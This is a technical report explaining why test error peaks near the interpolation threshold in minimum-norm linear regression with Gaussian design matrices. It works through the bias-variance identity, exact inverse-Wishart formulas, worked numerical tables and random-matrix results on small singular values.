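# Double descent near the interpolation threshold: how random Gaussian design matrices produce the peak in test error

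## Linear regression, the pseudo-inverse and the interpolation threshold

Double descent is a pattern in a model's test error, its average error on data not used to fit it. As the model gains parameters, the test error first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Neural networks, random forests and linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, all show this pattern. Linear regression is useful for studying the peak because a little linear algebra is enough to find its cause.

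The peak also appears when the model stays the same and only the amount of data changes. Consider a linear model with p = 100 parameters, Gaussian inputs, true coefficients whose squares sum to 1, and label noise of variance 1/25. An exact formula in Belkin, Hsu and Xu's *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) gives an expected squared test error of about 0.41 for a least-squares fit to 80 training samples and about 3.98 for a fit to 98. The 18 extra samples make the error almost ten times larger, and larger than the 1.04 that would result from always predicting zero. Nakkiran (2019) studied this effect in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* under the name "sample-wise double descent".

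### The model and its test error

Write the training inputs as a design matrix X with n rows, one per sample, and p columns, one per feature. The labels, stacked into a vector y, follow

y = Xβ + ε,

where β holds the p true coefficients and ε is the label noise, n independent values with mean zero and variance σ². Each entry of X is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The features are therefore uncorrelated and have equal variance, a property that goes by the name "isotropic".

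Isotropic inputs make the test error simple. Suppose a fitting procedure returns the estimate b. On a new input x, its prediction misses the noiseless truth by x·(b − β), and because the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the square of that miss averages out to ‖b − β‖², the squared distance between the estimated and the true coefficients. The new label brings noise of its own, so

test error = σ² + ‖b − β‖².

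No estimate can remove the σ² term in the test error, and the rest is the excess error. A useful benchmark is the null error, ‖β‖², which is the excess error of always predicting zero. The ratio ‖β‖²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio, 25 in the example above.

The aspect ratio γ = p/n is the number of parameters divided by the number of samples. A model is overparameterized when γ is above 1 and underparameterized when it is below 1. Both fits in the example are overparameterized, with γ = 1.25 at 80 samples and about 1.02 at 98, so adding samples moved γ closer to 1.

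### Dividing by singular values

The least-squares estimate is the vector b that minimizes ‖y − Xb‖², the squared error on the training data. With at least as many samples as parameters there is normally one such vector. With fewer samples there are infinitely many, and every one of them reproduces the training labels exactly. The singular value decomposition covers both cases. It writes X as a sum of simple pieces,

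X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ,

where r is the rank of X (for Gaussian data, the smaller of n and p). The v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the p-dimensional space of inputs and coefficients, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors in the n-dimensional space of labels, and the positive numbers s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values. Multiplication by X turns v_k into s_k u_k. Put differently, s_k² is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along the direction v_k. Where s_k is small, the training inputs hardly vary in that direction, and the labels hold little evidence about it.

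To get from labels back to coefficients, one has to run this map in reverse. The matrix that does so is the pseudo-inverse,

X⁺ = (1/s₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + (1/s₂)v₂u₂ᵀ + … + (1/s_r)v_r u_rᵀ.

The pseudo-inverse X⁺ replaces each nonzero singular value s of X with 1/s and leaves zero singular values at zero. If X is square and invertible, X⁺ is the ordinary inverse. If X has full rank, X⁺ equals (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ when n ≥ p and Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ when n ≤ p.

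An example with two samples and two features shows how the factor 1/s amplifies noise when a singular value s is small. Let the rows of X be (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), two very similar inputs, and let β = (1, 1), so that the noiseless labels are 1.9 and 1.9. The singular values are 1.9, along the direction (1, 1), and 0.1, along the direction (1, −1). If the noise adds 0.1 to both labels, the estimate is about (1.05, 1.05), which is close to β. If the noise instead adds 0.1 to the first label and subtracts 0.1 from the second, the labels become 2.0 and 1.8, and the only coefficients that fit them are (2, 0). The two noise vectors have the same length, but the error in the coefficients is 19 times larger in the second case because the pseudo-inverse divides the noise by 0.1 instead of 1.9.

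### The minimum-norm solution and gradient descent

When n < p, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, and X⁺y is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest of them. Every least-squares solution has the form X⁺y + w, where w is in the null space of X, meaning Xw = 0. The estimate X⁺y lies in the row space of X, the set of all weighted sums of its rows, which is perpendicular to the null space. By Pythagoras, ‖X⁺y + w‖² = ‖X⁺y‖² + ‖w‖², so the norm is smallest when w = 0. In a 2023 Lecture Notes column for *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica justify choosing this solution by noting that the training data contain no information about the null-space part of β, so it is common to set that part of the estimate to zero.

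Gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most machine learning, ends at the same vector if it starts from zero. Each step replaces b by

b + tXᵀ(y − Xb),

where t is the step size. Whatever the vector y − Xb happens to be, Xᵀ times it is a weighted sum of the rows of X. Every step therefore lies in the row space, and so does every iterate. For any positive t up to 1/s₁², where s₁ is the largest singular value, the iterates converge to a least-squares solution, and the row space contains only one of those, X⁺y. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, set out this proof in a few lines. The start at zero matters, since the steps never touch the null-space part of b, and a run from another starting point would keep whatever it had there. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖b‖² to the training error, also tends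 to X⁺y as λ shrinks to zero, a fact that *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) uses to treat the two estimators together.

### The two parts of the error

Everything about the peak follows from putting y = Xβ + ε into X⁺y and subtracting the result from β:

β − X⁺y = (I − X⁺X)β − X⁺ε.

The matrix X⁺X projects a vector onto the row space of X, so I − X⁺X keeps only the null-space part. The first term is the part of β that has no effect on the training labels, which means the data cannot determine it. The second term is the label noise after the pseudo-inverse has divided it by the singular values.

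One of these terms lies in the null space and the other in the row space, so they are perpendicular. (The algebra agrees: X⁺XX⁺ = X⁺ is one of the defining properties of the pseudo-inverse, and so (I − X⁺X)X⁺ = 0.) Their squared lengths simply add:

‖X⁺y − β‖² = ‖(I − X⁺X)β‖² + ‖X⁺ε‖².

Mattsson and colleagues stress that this identity needs no statistical assumption and holds for each individual data set. Assumptions enter only with averages. The component of X⁺ε along v_k is u_k·ε divided by s_k, and since u_k has length 1, u_k·ε has variance σ². Averaged over the noise, the second term is therefore

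σ² (1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + … + 1/s_r²).

In the two-by-two example, the sum in brackets is about 100.3, of which the smaller singular value contributes 100. McKelvey (2023) points out in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* that such a sum is at least r² divided by the sum of the squared singular values, with equality when all the singular values are equal. That minimum is about 1.1 in the example, so the near-duplication of the two inputs makes the sum about 90 times larger than it would be at the minimum.

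The first term is called the bias, and the second, averaged over the noise, is the variance. Both are defined for a fixed X, as in the analysis by Hastie and colleagues. The bias is the error of the average estimate over all possible draws of the noise, and the variance is the scatter around that average. Nakkiran divides the same total differently by also averaging over the random inputs, which moves some of the null-space term into the variance. With half as many samples as parameters, that term averages ½‖β‖², of which Nakkiran counts ¼‖β‖² as bias and ¼‖β‖² as variance. The sum over 1/s² is part of the variance under both conventions, and it alone causes the peak.

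The same decomposition gives the error that noise adds to the prediction on a single test input x, which is the sum over all k of (x·v_k)(u_k·ε)/s_k. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* uses this expression to show that a prediction goes badly wrong when, for some k, the singular value s_k is small, the training noise has a sizeable component along u_k, and the test input has a sizeable component along v_k. If any one of these conditions is missing, the term for that k stays modest. For example, the term is zero for a test input perpendicular to v_k, however small s_k is.

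### The threshold

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. For unregularized linear regression with a full-rank X, this is n = p, or γ = 1. We can see why test error peaks there by following the two terms of the identity above as samples are added one at a time with p fixed.

With no samples, the null space is the whole space and the bias equals ‖β‖². Each new sample can only shrink the null space. At n = p the null space contains only the zero vector, so the bias is zero for all n ≥ p.

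The noise term, by contrast, grows at first as samples are added. Mattsson and colleagues observe that for n ≤ p, X⁺ε is the shortest vector θ that solves Xθ = ε. Each further sample adds an equation, and the shortest vector that satisfies all the equations cannot be shorter than the shortest that satisfies only the old ones. The noise term therefore never shrinks as n rises to p. Beyond n = p, the system has more equations than unknowns and generally no exact solution, so this argument no longer applies. Instead, each additional sample adds to XᵀX, which lowers the sum of 1/s² or leaves it unchanged. Averaged over the noise, the variance is therefore highest at n = p.

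In a simulation by Mattsson and colleagues with 1,000 parameters and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the squared error accordingly fell while the shrinking bias dominated, rose as n approached 1,000, and then broadly fell again. The same pattern explains the opening example, where going from 80 to 98 samples removes a little bias and adds a lot of variance.

Counting the exact fits also explains the peak. When n is well below p, there are many, some with small norm. At n = p there is exactly one, and as Nakkiran explains, it must have a large norm to fit the noise as well as the signal. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) makes the same point in terms of information: at the peak, the fit passes through every noisy label with the fewest possible degrees of freedom, which makes its predictions extremely sensitive to the noise. The explanation also extends beyond ordinary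 regression. For solvable models, including random-feature and kernel methods, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) attributes the peak to a variance that diverges near the point where the sample covariance matrix, here XᵀX/n, becomes singular.

### From the U-shaped curve to double descent

Textbooks usually hold the data fixed and vary the number of model parameters. A model with too few parameters misses real structure, and one with too many fits chance patterns in the sample, so the test error traces a U. The usual conclusion is that a model with zero training error has overfitted and will predict poorly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the interpolation threshold and found that the error falls again, often below the bottom of the U. They named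 this shape "double descent", and the name spread after the paper appeared in a journal in 2019. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from as early as 1989.

Hastie and colleagues offer an intuition for why more parameters can help once the fit is already exact. Extra columns in X let the same labels be matched by spreading the coefficients over more features, so the shortest exact fit generally gets shorter and the variance falls. The division of error into bias and variance still holds, but, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, variance need not keep growing with the size of the model. A larger model is not always better, though, because past the threshold the null space grows with p, and so does the bias in a model that already includes every relevant feature.

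The linear model above has no first descent in test error as p rises. It contains all the relevant features, so its bias is zero for every p up to n, and its error climbs until the threshold and only then falls. The first descent does appear when n varies and p is fixed, provided the signal is stronger than the noise. It also appears as p varies in some models that leave out relevant features, where each added parameter can reduce the error from the missing features.

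## The exact test error for Gaussian data

The bias and variance in the previous section belong to one fixed design matrix X. The training inputs are random too, so the error to expect before any data arrive is the average of both parts over X. When the entries of X are independent standard normal variables and the model includes every relevant feature, this average has an exact formula at any finite n and p. The expected excess error is

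- σ²p/(n − p − 1) when n is at least p + 2,
- infinite when n is p − 1, p or p + 1,
- ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) when n is at most p − 2.

The case with fewer parameters than samples goes back to *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (1983). In it, Breiman and Freedman found that prediction error is smallest when the number of variables is a small fraction of the number of data points. Belkin and colleagues added the case p ≥ n, so one theorem covers both sides of the peak. Their theorem gives the full test error and allows for omitted features, which a later section discusses.

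### The bias: projecting onto a random subspace

The bias is zero for n ≥ p. For n < p, it is ‖β‖² − ‖X⁺Xβ‖², where X⁺Xβ is the projection of β onto the row space of X, an n-dimensional subspace of ℝᵖ. We therefore need the average of ‖X⁺Xβ‖².

The density of a standard normal vector depends only on the vector's length, so applying the same rotation to every row of X does not change the distribution of X. The row space therefore has no preferred direction, and the average of ‖X⁺Xβ‖² can depend on β only through the length of β.

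This lets us replace β by a vector of the same length along any coordinate axis. Let e_j be the unit vector along axis j, and let c be the average of ‖X⁺Xe_j‖², which is the same for every j. Adding these squared lengths over all p axes gives the trace of X⁺X, the sum of its diagonal entries. A projection onto an n-dimensional space has n eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its trace is n. Hence pc = n and c = n/p. On average the row space captures a fraction n/p of ‖β‖², and the bias is

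‖β‖²(1 − n/p).

Each additional sample thus removes the same amount of bias, ‖β‖²/p, until none is left at n = p.

### The variance: the trace of an inverse Wishart matrix

The variance is σ² times the sum of 1/s². The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ when n ≤ p and of XᵀX when n ≥ p, so this sum is the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ or (XᵀX)⁻¹, respectively. We start with n ≤ p. The entries of XXᵀ are the dot products between pairs of training inputs. When X has independent standard normal entries, XXᵀ is called a Wishart matrix and its inverse an inverse Wishart matrix. We need the expected trace of that inverse.

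The i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is one over the squared distance from the i-th training input to the span of the others. To see this, write x_i for the i-th row of X and c_i for the i-th column of the pseudo-inverse X⁺. The diagonal entry equals ‖c_i‖², because (X⁺)ᵀX⁺ = (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Since XX⁺ is the identity matrix here, c_i has dot product 1 with x_i and 0 with every other row. Let d_i be the part of x_i perpendicular to the span of the other rows, so that ‖d_i‖ is the distance from x_i to that span. Since c_i lies in the row space and is perpendicular to the other rows, it is a multiple of d_i, and c_i·x_i = 1 gives c_i = d_i/‖d_i‖². The diagonal entry is therefore 1/‖d_i‖². *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (Holzmüller, 2020) derives this identity from the formula for inverting a matrix in blocks.

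We can check this on the two-by-two example from the previous section. Its rows are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and each is about 0.141 from the line spanned by the other. The inverse square of this distance is about 50.14, so the sum over both rows is about 100.3, which matches the total computed from the singular values.

For Gaussian data we also know the distribution of the distance. The other n − 1 rows span a space of n − 1 dimensions, and we can rotate the coordinates so that this span fills the first n − 1 axes. Because x_i is independent of the other rows, the rotation does not change its distribution. Its squared distance to the span is then the sum of the squares of its last p − n + 1 coordinates, which are independent standard normal variables, so it is a chi-square variable with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. For n ≥ p the same argument applies to the columns of X, with n and p exchanged.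 In both cases, each diagonal entry is one over a chi-square variable with |p − n| + 1 degrees of freedom.

The mean of that reciprocal takes one integral. The chi-square density with k degrees of freedom is proportional to x^(k/2 − 1)e^(−x/2). Multiplying it by 1/x lowers the exponent of x by one, which gives the shape of the density with k − 2 degrees of freedom, and the ratio of the two normalizing constants is 1/(k − 2). If k is 1 or 2, the integral diverges at zero and the mean is infinite. Putting k = |p − n| + 1, each diagonal entry has mean 1/(|p − n| − 1), or infinity when |p − n| is at most 1. There are as many entries as the smaller of n and p, so the variance is

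σ² min(n, p)/(|p − n| − 1).

Together with the bias, this is the formula at the start of the section.

The mean is infinite at n = p and also one sample away on either side. The distance falls below a small number δ only if all k leftover coordinates are small at once, which has a probability roughly proportional to δᵏ. The diagonal entry is then above 1/δ². Each time δ halves, the entry grows fourfold and the probability shrinks by a factor of 2ᵏ. At n = p, k = 1, so each halving adds about twice as much to the mean as the one before. One sample away on either side, k = 2, so each halving adds about the same amount and the total is still infinite. With k = 3, each halving adds about half as much as the one before, so the sum converges.

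For n ≥ p + 2, the result also holds when the features are correlated. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) restates it for Gaussian inputs with any invertible covariance matrix Σ. The mean of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is then Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), and the test error weights the coefficient errors by Σ because the test inputs have the same covariance. Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel, leaving σ²p/(n − p − 1). They do not cancel when there are more parameters than samples. Holzmüller shows that in that regime, rescaling the features to be isotropic often lowers the variance and never raises it.

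### A worked example with 100 parameters

Take the numbers from the start of the report: p = 100, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The formula gives these values.

| Samples n | Bias | Variance | Expected excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.004 | 0.904 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.041 | 0.541 |
| 80 | 0.200 | 0.168 | 0.368 |
| 90 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 98 | 0.020 | 3.920 | 3.940 |
| 99 | 0.010 | infinite | infinite |
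| 100 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 101 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 102 | 0 | 4.000 | 4.000 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Going from 80 to 90 samples lowers the bias by 0.10 but raises the variance by 0.23, so the error is already rising well before the threshold. It reaches the null error of 1 at 95 samples (0.05 bias plus 0.95 variance) and falls back to 1 at 105. Between those two sizes, the fitted model does worse on average than always predicting zero.

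The variance depends mostly on |p − n|, so it is nearly the same at 98 samples as at 102. The small difference comes from the numerator, min(n, p). Even at 200 samples, the spread of the singular values raises the variance. If all the singular values equalled √n, which would keep the average size of the inputs the same, the variance would be σ²p/n. At n = 200 that is 0.02, about half the value in the table. At n = 102 it is about 0.039, and the value in the table is 102 times larger.

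Many papers use a simpler version of the formula that holds in the limit where n and p both grow and γ = p/n stays constant. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit as its standard reference curve. The excess error in this limit is γσ²/(1 − γ) for γ below 1 and ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1. The limit drops the 1 that the exact formula subtracts in its denominators. This makes little difference far from the threshold. At 80 samples the limit gives 0.36, against an exact 0.37. At 98 samples it gives 1.98, about half the exact 3.94, and it is infinite only at γ = 1.

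### A gap in the proof at the infinite cases

The derivation above adds up diagonal entries one at a time. Belkin and colleagues instead wrote the average of ‖X⁺ε‖² as the trace of a product of two matrices, the mean of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ and the covariance matrix of the noise. This works when |p − n| is at least 2. Holzmüller noticed that it breaks down for n = p − 1, p and p + 1, because the mean of the whole matrix (XXᵀ)⁻¹ does not exist there. He found that standard references on the inverse Wishart distribution leave the mean unspecified in this range.

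The off-diagonal entries cause the problem. Flipping the sign of one row of X leaves the distribution of X unchanged but reverses the sign of the off-diagonal entries that involve that row, so each off-diagonal entry is distributed symmetrically about zero. Close to the threshold, its positive and negative parts both have infinite averages, so its own average is undefined. The noise covariance multiplies these averages by zero because the noise in different labels is uncorrelated, but the products are still undefined.

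Holzmüller's repair uses only the diagonal entries, whose sum is the trace, instead of the mean of the whole matrix. These entries are all positive, so the mean of their sum equals the sum of their means, even when those means are infinite. He then uses the distance argument to show that each entry is one over a chi-square variable. To find its mean, he multiplies it by an independent chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, which has mean 1 and so doesn't change the result. Up to a constant, the product follows the F distribution, which describes ratios of chi-square variables and has a known mean. For the three infinite cases, he checks directly that the tail of the F density is too heavy for a finite mean. The resulting formula is the same as that of Belkin and colleagues.

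### One training run at the threshold

Even when the mean error is infinite, the error of any single training run is finite, because a Gaussian X has full rank with probability 1 and the estimate is then well defined. The probability of a very large error falls too slowly, as the error grows, for the mean to be finite.

The geometry of the previous pages gives the whole distribution of the noise term ‖X⁺ε‖² in one run, as well as its mean. Rotating the n-dimensional label space also leaves the distribution of X unchanged, so only the length of the noise vector ε matters, and we can assume ε points along the first coordinate. When n ≤ p, the noise term is then ‖ε‖² times the first diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. That entry is the reciprocal of a chi-square variable with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom, independent of ε.

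At n = p = 100, that variable is the square of a single standard normal z. If the label noise is also Gaussian, ‖ε‖² is close to 100σ² = 4 in nearly every run, so the excess error is about 4/z². Its median is about 8.7. Roughly 95% of runs have an excess error above 1, so they do worse than predicting zero. About 16% have an excess error above 100, and about 1.6% have one above 10,000. The mean diverges because, in this tail, raising the threshold a hundredfold makes an error above it only about ten times less likely.

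The median, unlike the mean, has a finite peak. It is about 8.7 at 100 samples, just under 3 at 99 and 101, and about 1.7 at 98 and 102. (For n > p the same ratio holds, with the squared length of the noise measured only within the column space of X.) The median is well below the mean even where the mean is finite, at 1.7 compared with 3.94 for 98 samples.

The mean error is infinite at n = p for every p and any nonzero label noise, so the mean alone is a poor guide to the error of a typical run. With one sample and one parameter, the excess error is ε²/x², where x is the single training input. Its mean is infinite, yet half of all runs have an error below σ², which is 0.04 here. For larger p, the median error at the threshold is about 2.2pσ², which is large in the example because all hundred noisy labels affect the fit. If σ² were 0.0001 instead of 0.04, the median error with 100 parameters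 would be about 0.02, a small fraction of the null error, and the mean would still be infinite.

In simulations at n = p, the average error over repeated runs never settles down. It tends to grow in proportion to the number of runs, because a longer series is likely to include a more extreme draw. Two or three samples away from the threshold, the mean is finite but the variance of the error across runs is infinite, so averages converge slowly. When Holzmüller estimated the noise error of models with 30 parameters, he averaged at least 10,000 random draws per estimate, but he left sample sizes 28 to 32 out of his plot because the estimates there varied too much.

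Further from the threshold, the formula describes individual runs well. In the example, the excess error at 50 samples has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of about 0.07 across runs, nearly all of it from the bias. At 200 samples the mean is 0.040 and the standard deviation about 0.008. Belkin and colleagues bound the probability that a single run differs greatly from the formula. For the bias, the chance of a deviation larger than ‖β‖²·tn/p, for any t between 0 and 1, is at most 2e^(−nt²/12). Their bound for the noise term also depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of X. As p approaches n, that ratio can become very large, which makes the bound uninformative.

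## Why nearly square random matrices have tiny singular values

The bound on the noise term fails near the threshold because the smallest singular value of X falls almost to zero there. It is about 4.1 for a 100 × 200 Gaussian matrix, but its median for a 100 × 100 one is about 0.054. The largest singular value changes much less. For a big Gaussian matrix it is close to √n + √p, which is about 24 for the 100 × 200 matrix and 20 for the 100 × 100 one. The pseudo-inverse divides by the singular values, so in the direction with the smallest singular value it multiplies the noise variance by about 0.06 for the 100 × 200 matrix and typically by about 340 for the 100 × 100 one.

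### Adding a row to the data

If a matrix has full rank before and after a row is added, whether or not it is random, the new row can move its smallest nonzero singular value in only one direction. That direction depends on where the matrix is relative to the interpolation threshold.

If n ≥ p, the smallest singular value is the minimum of ‖Xb‖ over all vectors b of length 1. Adding a row x changes ‖Xb‖² to ‖Xb‖² + (x·b)², which is at least as large for every b, so the minimum cannot fall. If n < p, the smallest singular value is the length of the shortest weighted sum of the rows, with squared weights that add up to 1. Giving a new row a weight of zero recovers every weighted sum that was available before, so the minimum cannot rise.

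This is one part of Cauchy's interlacing theorem, by which the old and new singular values alternate in size:

s₁′ ≥ s₁ ≥ s₂′ ≥ s₂ ≥ …

In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) apply the theorem to added rows in a proof about ridge regression, discussed in a later section. McKelvey applies it to added columns, where the data are fixed and the model grows. The smallest singular value then never rises until p = n and never falls afterwards, so it reaches its minimum at the threshold, as it does when rows are added.

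The two similar inputs from the first section illustrate the theorem. The single row (1, 0.9) has one singular value, about 1.35. Adding the row (0.9, 1) gives the values 1.9 and 0.1, one on each side of 1.35. Adding a third row, (0.5, −0.5), changes the values to 1.9 and about 0.71. The sum of 1/s² is 0.55 with one row, 100.3 with two, and 2.2 with three.

Interlacing determines the direction of each change but not its size, which can be zero. McKelvey gives an example with 10 equally spaced data points and complex exponentials as features. If the frequencies are chosen well, the first 10 columns of the design matrix are perpendicular and equally long, and all the singular values equal √10 ≈ 3.2, even when the matrix is square. So a square matrix need not have a small singular value, and the small ones in Gaussian matrices must come from the randomness of their rows.

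### The last direction

Far below the threshold, Gaussian rows are nearly perpendicular. Each has length near √p, and the dot product of two of them is typically also around √p in size, which is small compared with the squared length p. As Nakkiran notes, any fixed weighted sum of the rows, with squared weights adding up to 1, is a vector of p standard normal entries, so its squared length averages p. With only a few rows, all such sums have length near √p, so every singular value is also near √p. This holds only when n is much smaller than p. With 100 parameters and 25 samples, the smallest singular value is already down to about 5, half of √p.

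For the other extreme, Nakkiran offers a thought experiment. Suppose we have p − 1 samples that are as well behaved as possible, each √p times a different coordinate unit vector. They have the typical length of Gaussian rows, and all p − 1 singular values equal √p. They cover every coordinate axis except the last. A new Gaussian sample has a part g in the p − 1 directions already covered and a component z along the last axis. The squared length of g averages p − 1, and z² averages 1. With p = 100, about 99% of the new sample's squared length lies in directions the earlier samples covered, and the remaining 1% or so is the only information about the last axis.

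We can bound the smallest singular value by combining the rows so that everything in the seen directions cancels. We weight the old rows by the entries of g and the new row by −√p. The first p − 1 coordinates of the sum are then √p·g − √p·g = 0, and the last is −√p·z, so the sum has length √p·|z|. The squares of the weights add up to ‖g‖² + p, or about 2p. Rescaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 gives a sum of length about |z|/√2, which is an upper bound on the smallest singular value. The median of |z| is 0.67, so for p = 100 adding one sample typically reduces the smallest singular value from 10 to about 0.5.

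In the published note, the old rows have length p, but Gaussian rows have length about √p. With the note's scaling, the squared weights add up to about p², not the 2p² given there. The smallest singular value still falls to roughly a constant, so the conclusion holds.

### How much each sample adds to the variance

Real Gaussian rows are not exactly perpendicular, and this makes the drop larger than in the thought experiment. Nakkiran derives a formula for the general case. For n < p, let h be the distance from the new row x to the row space of X, and let w = (Xᵀ)⁺x be the weights that build the rest of x out of the old rows. Then the sum of 1/s² grows by exactly

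(1 + ‖w‖²)/h².

The numerator and denominator have the same meaning as in the thought experiment. Subtracting from x the weighted sum of old rows that matches it best leaves a vector of length h. The squared weights in this combination, including the weight of 1 on x, add up to 1 + ‖w‖², so the smallest singular value of X′ is at most h/√(1 + ‖w‖²). In the two-by-two example, h² is about 0.0199 and w is about 0.994, so the second sample adds about 99.7 to the earlier 0.55, which gives the same total of 100.3 as before.

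For Gaussian data, w and h are independent because they depend on perpendicular parts of x. Write T for the sum of 1/s² before the new sample. Averaged over x, ‖w‖² is equal to T. Small singular values that are already present therefore make the next increase bigger. Nakkiran replaces h² by its mean, p − n, so that one more sample increases T by about

(1 + T)/(p − n).

Let f = n/p, the fraction of the way to the threshold. Each sample moves f forward by 1/p, so for large p the rule turns into the differential equation

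dT/df = (1 + T)/(1 − f).

Since T is zero when there are no data, the solution is T = f/(1 − f), or 1/(γ − 1) in terms of the aspect ratio. This is the variance curve (per unit of σ²) from the previous section. The T on the right-hand side accounts for most of the peak. Without it, the solution would be −ln(1 − f), which is only 3.9 at f = 0.98, instead of 49.

The only approximation here is replacing h² with its mean, p − n. We can remove it by using the mean of 1/h², which is 1/(p − n − 2) by the chi-square result in the previous section. Each sample then multiplies the mean of 1 + T by (p − n − 1)/(p − n − 2). Multiplying these factors from n = 0 gives a mean of n/(p − n − 1) for T, which is exact for Gaussian data. The approximation gives n/(p − n + 1), which is no larger than p even at the threshold. The infinite mean thus comes from the occasional sample that lies very close to the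 span of the others.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, describes all the singular values of a large random matrix at once. Start with γ ≤ 1 and consider the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, which are the numbers s²/n. As n and p grow with γ fixed, the eigenvalues spread out over an interval with density

√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx), where a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)².

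The entries of X do not have to be Gaussian, as long as they are independent and share one distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

When there are far more samples than parameters, a and b are both close to 1, so the data measure every direction about equally well. The interval widens as γ rises, from [0.09, 2.91] at γ = 0.5 to [0.003, 3.80] at γ = 0.9, and its lower edge reaches zero at γ = 1. For γ above 1, the law applies to XXᵀ/p, with 1/γ in place of γ. On both sides of the threshold, the singular values of X fill the range from |√n − √p| to √n + √p.

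The law gives only the proportion of eigenvalues in each range, so it allows a few to fall below the lower edge. *The smallest eigenvalue of a large dimensional Wishart matrix* proves that, for Gaussian entries, none do in the limit, because the smallest eigenvalue converges to (1 − √γ)² with probability 1.

The table applies this to 100 parameters. The last column is the exact mean from the previous section.

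| Samples n | Lower edge for s, \|√n − 10\| | 1/s² at the edge | Mean of the sum of all 1/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| 81 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 0.51 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 121 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 0.06 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

At these sizes the smallest singular value is usually slightly above the edge, but its share of the total still increases as we approach the threshold.

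We can also get the variance from the law, by averaging 1/x over the density. This takes one standard integral. For any 0 < a < b, the integral of √((b − x)(x − a))/x from a to b is (π/2)(√b − √a)². With the edges above, √b − √a is 2√γ, so the integral is 2πγ and the density adds up to 1, as it should. The average of 1/x has x² in the denominator instead of x. Substituting x = 1/y turns it into the same kind of integral, with edges 1/b and 1/a and an extra factor √(ab), and the result is (π/2)(√b − √a)²/√(ab). Since √(ab) = 1 − γ, the average of 1/x is

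1/(1 − γ).

Each of the p eigenvalues x contributes 1/(nx) to the sum of 1/s², so the sum tends to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying it by σ² gives the limiting variance for γ < 1.

Close to the threshold, the variance grows only like 1/(1 − γ), although an eigenvalue near the lower edge, which is about (1 − γ)²/4, contributes on the order of 1/(1 − γ)². Only a fraction of the eigenvalues, roughly proportional to 1 − γ, lies that low, which cancels one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

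At γ = 1, the density is √(4/x − 1)/(2π), which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The p singular values are therefore spread between 0 and 2√p. Near zero, the typical gap between neighbours is π/(2√p), or about 0.16 when p = 100. The smallest singular value should be within about one gap of zero, so it should be on the order of 1/√p.

### The smallest singular value of a square matrix

The gap argument is not a proof, because the Marchenko–Pastur law does not control an individual eigenvalue at the edge when γ = 1. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and his associates, who wanted to know how accurately a computer could invert a large matrix, guessed that the smallest singular value of a random n × n matrix is about 1/√n. Stephen Smale later conjectured a more precise form, and Alan Edelman proved it for Gaussian matrices in 1988. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *The least singular value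 of a random square matrix is O(n^{-1/2})*, completed the proof for general independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and a bounded fourth moment.

Their upper estimate resembles the thought experiment about the last sample. They take one column of the matrix and subtract its projection onto the span of the others, which leaves a vector with length of order 1. The squared weights that express the projection in terms of the other columns sum to order n, so dividing the length by the square root of this sum gives a smallest singular value of order 1/√n. In the thought experiment, the old rows were perpendicular, so their squared weights summed to only about 1 and the smallest singular value fell only to a constant. For a real 100 × 100 Gaussian matrix, the median smallest singular value is about nine times smaller than the 0.5 in the thought experiment.

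Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix*, proved a lower bound that covers both square and rectangular matrices. For an N × n matrix with N ≥ n and light-tailed entries, the smallest singular value is, with high probability, at least of the order √N − √(n − 1). The bound holds only up to a constant factor, but the expression gives values close to those at the start of the section, about 4.2 for a 200 × 100 matrix (a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values) and about 0.050 for a 100 × 100 one.

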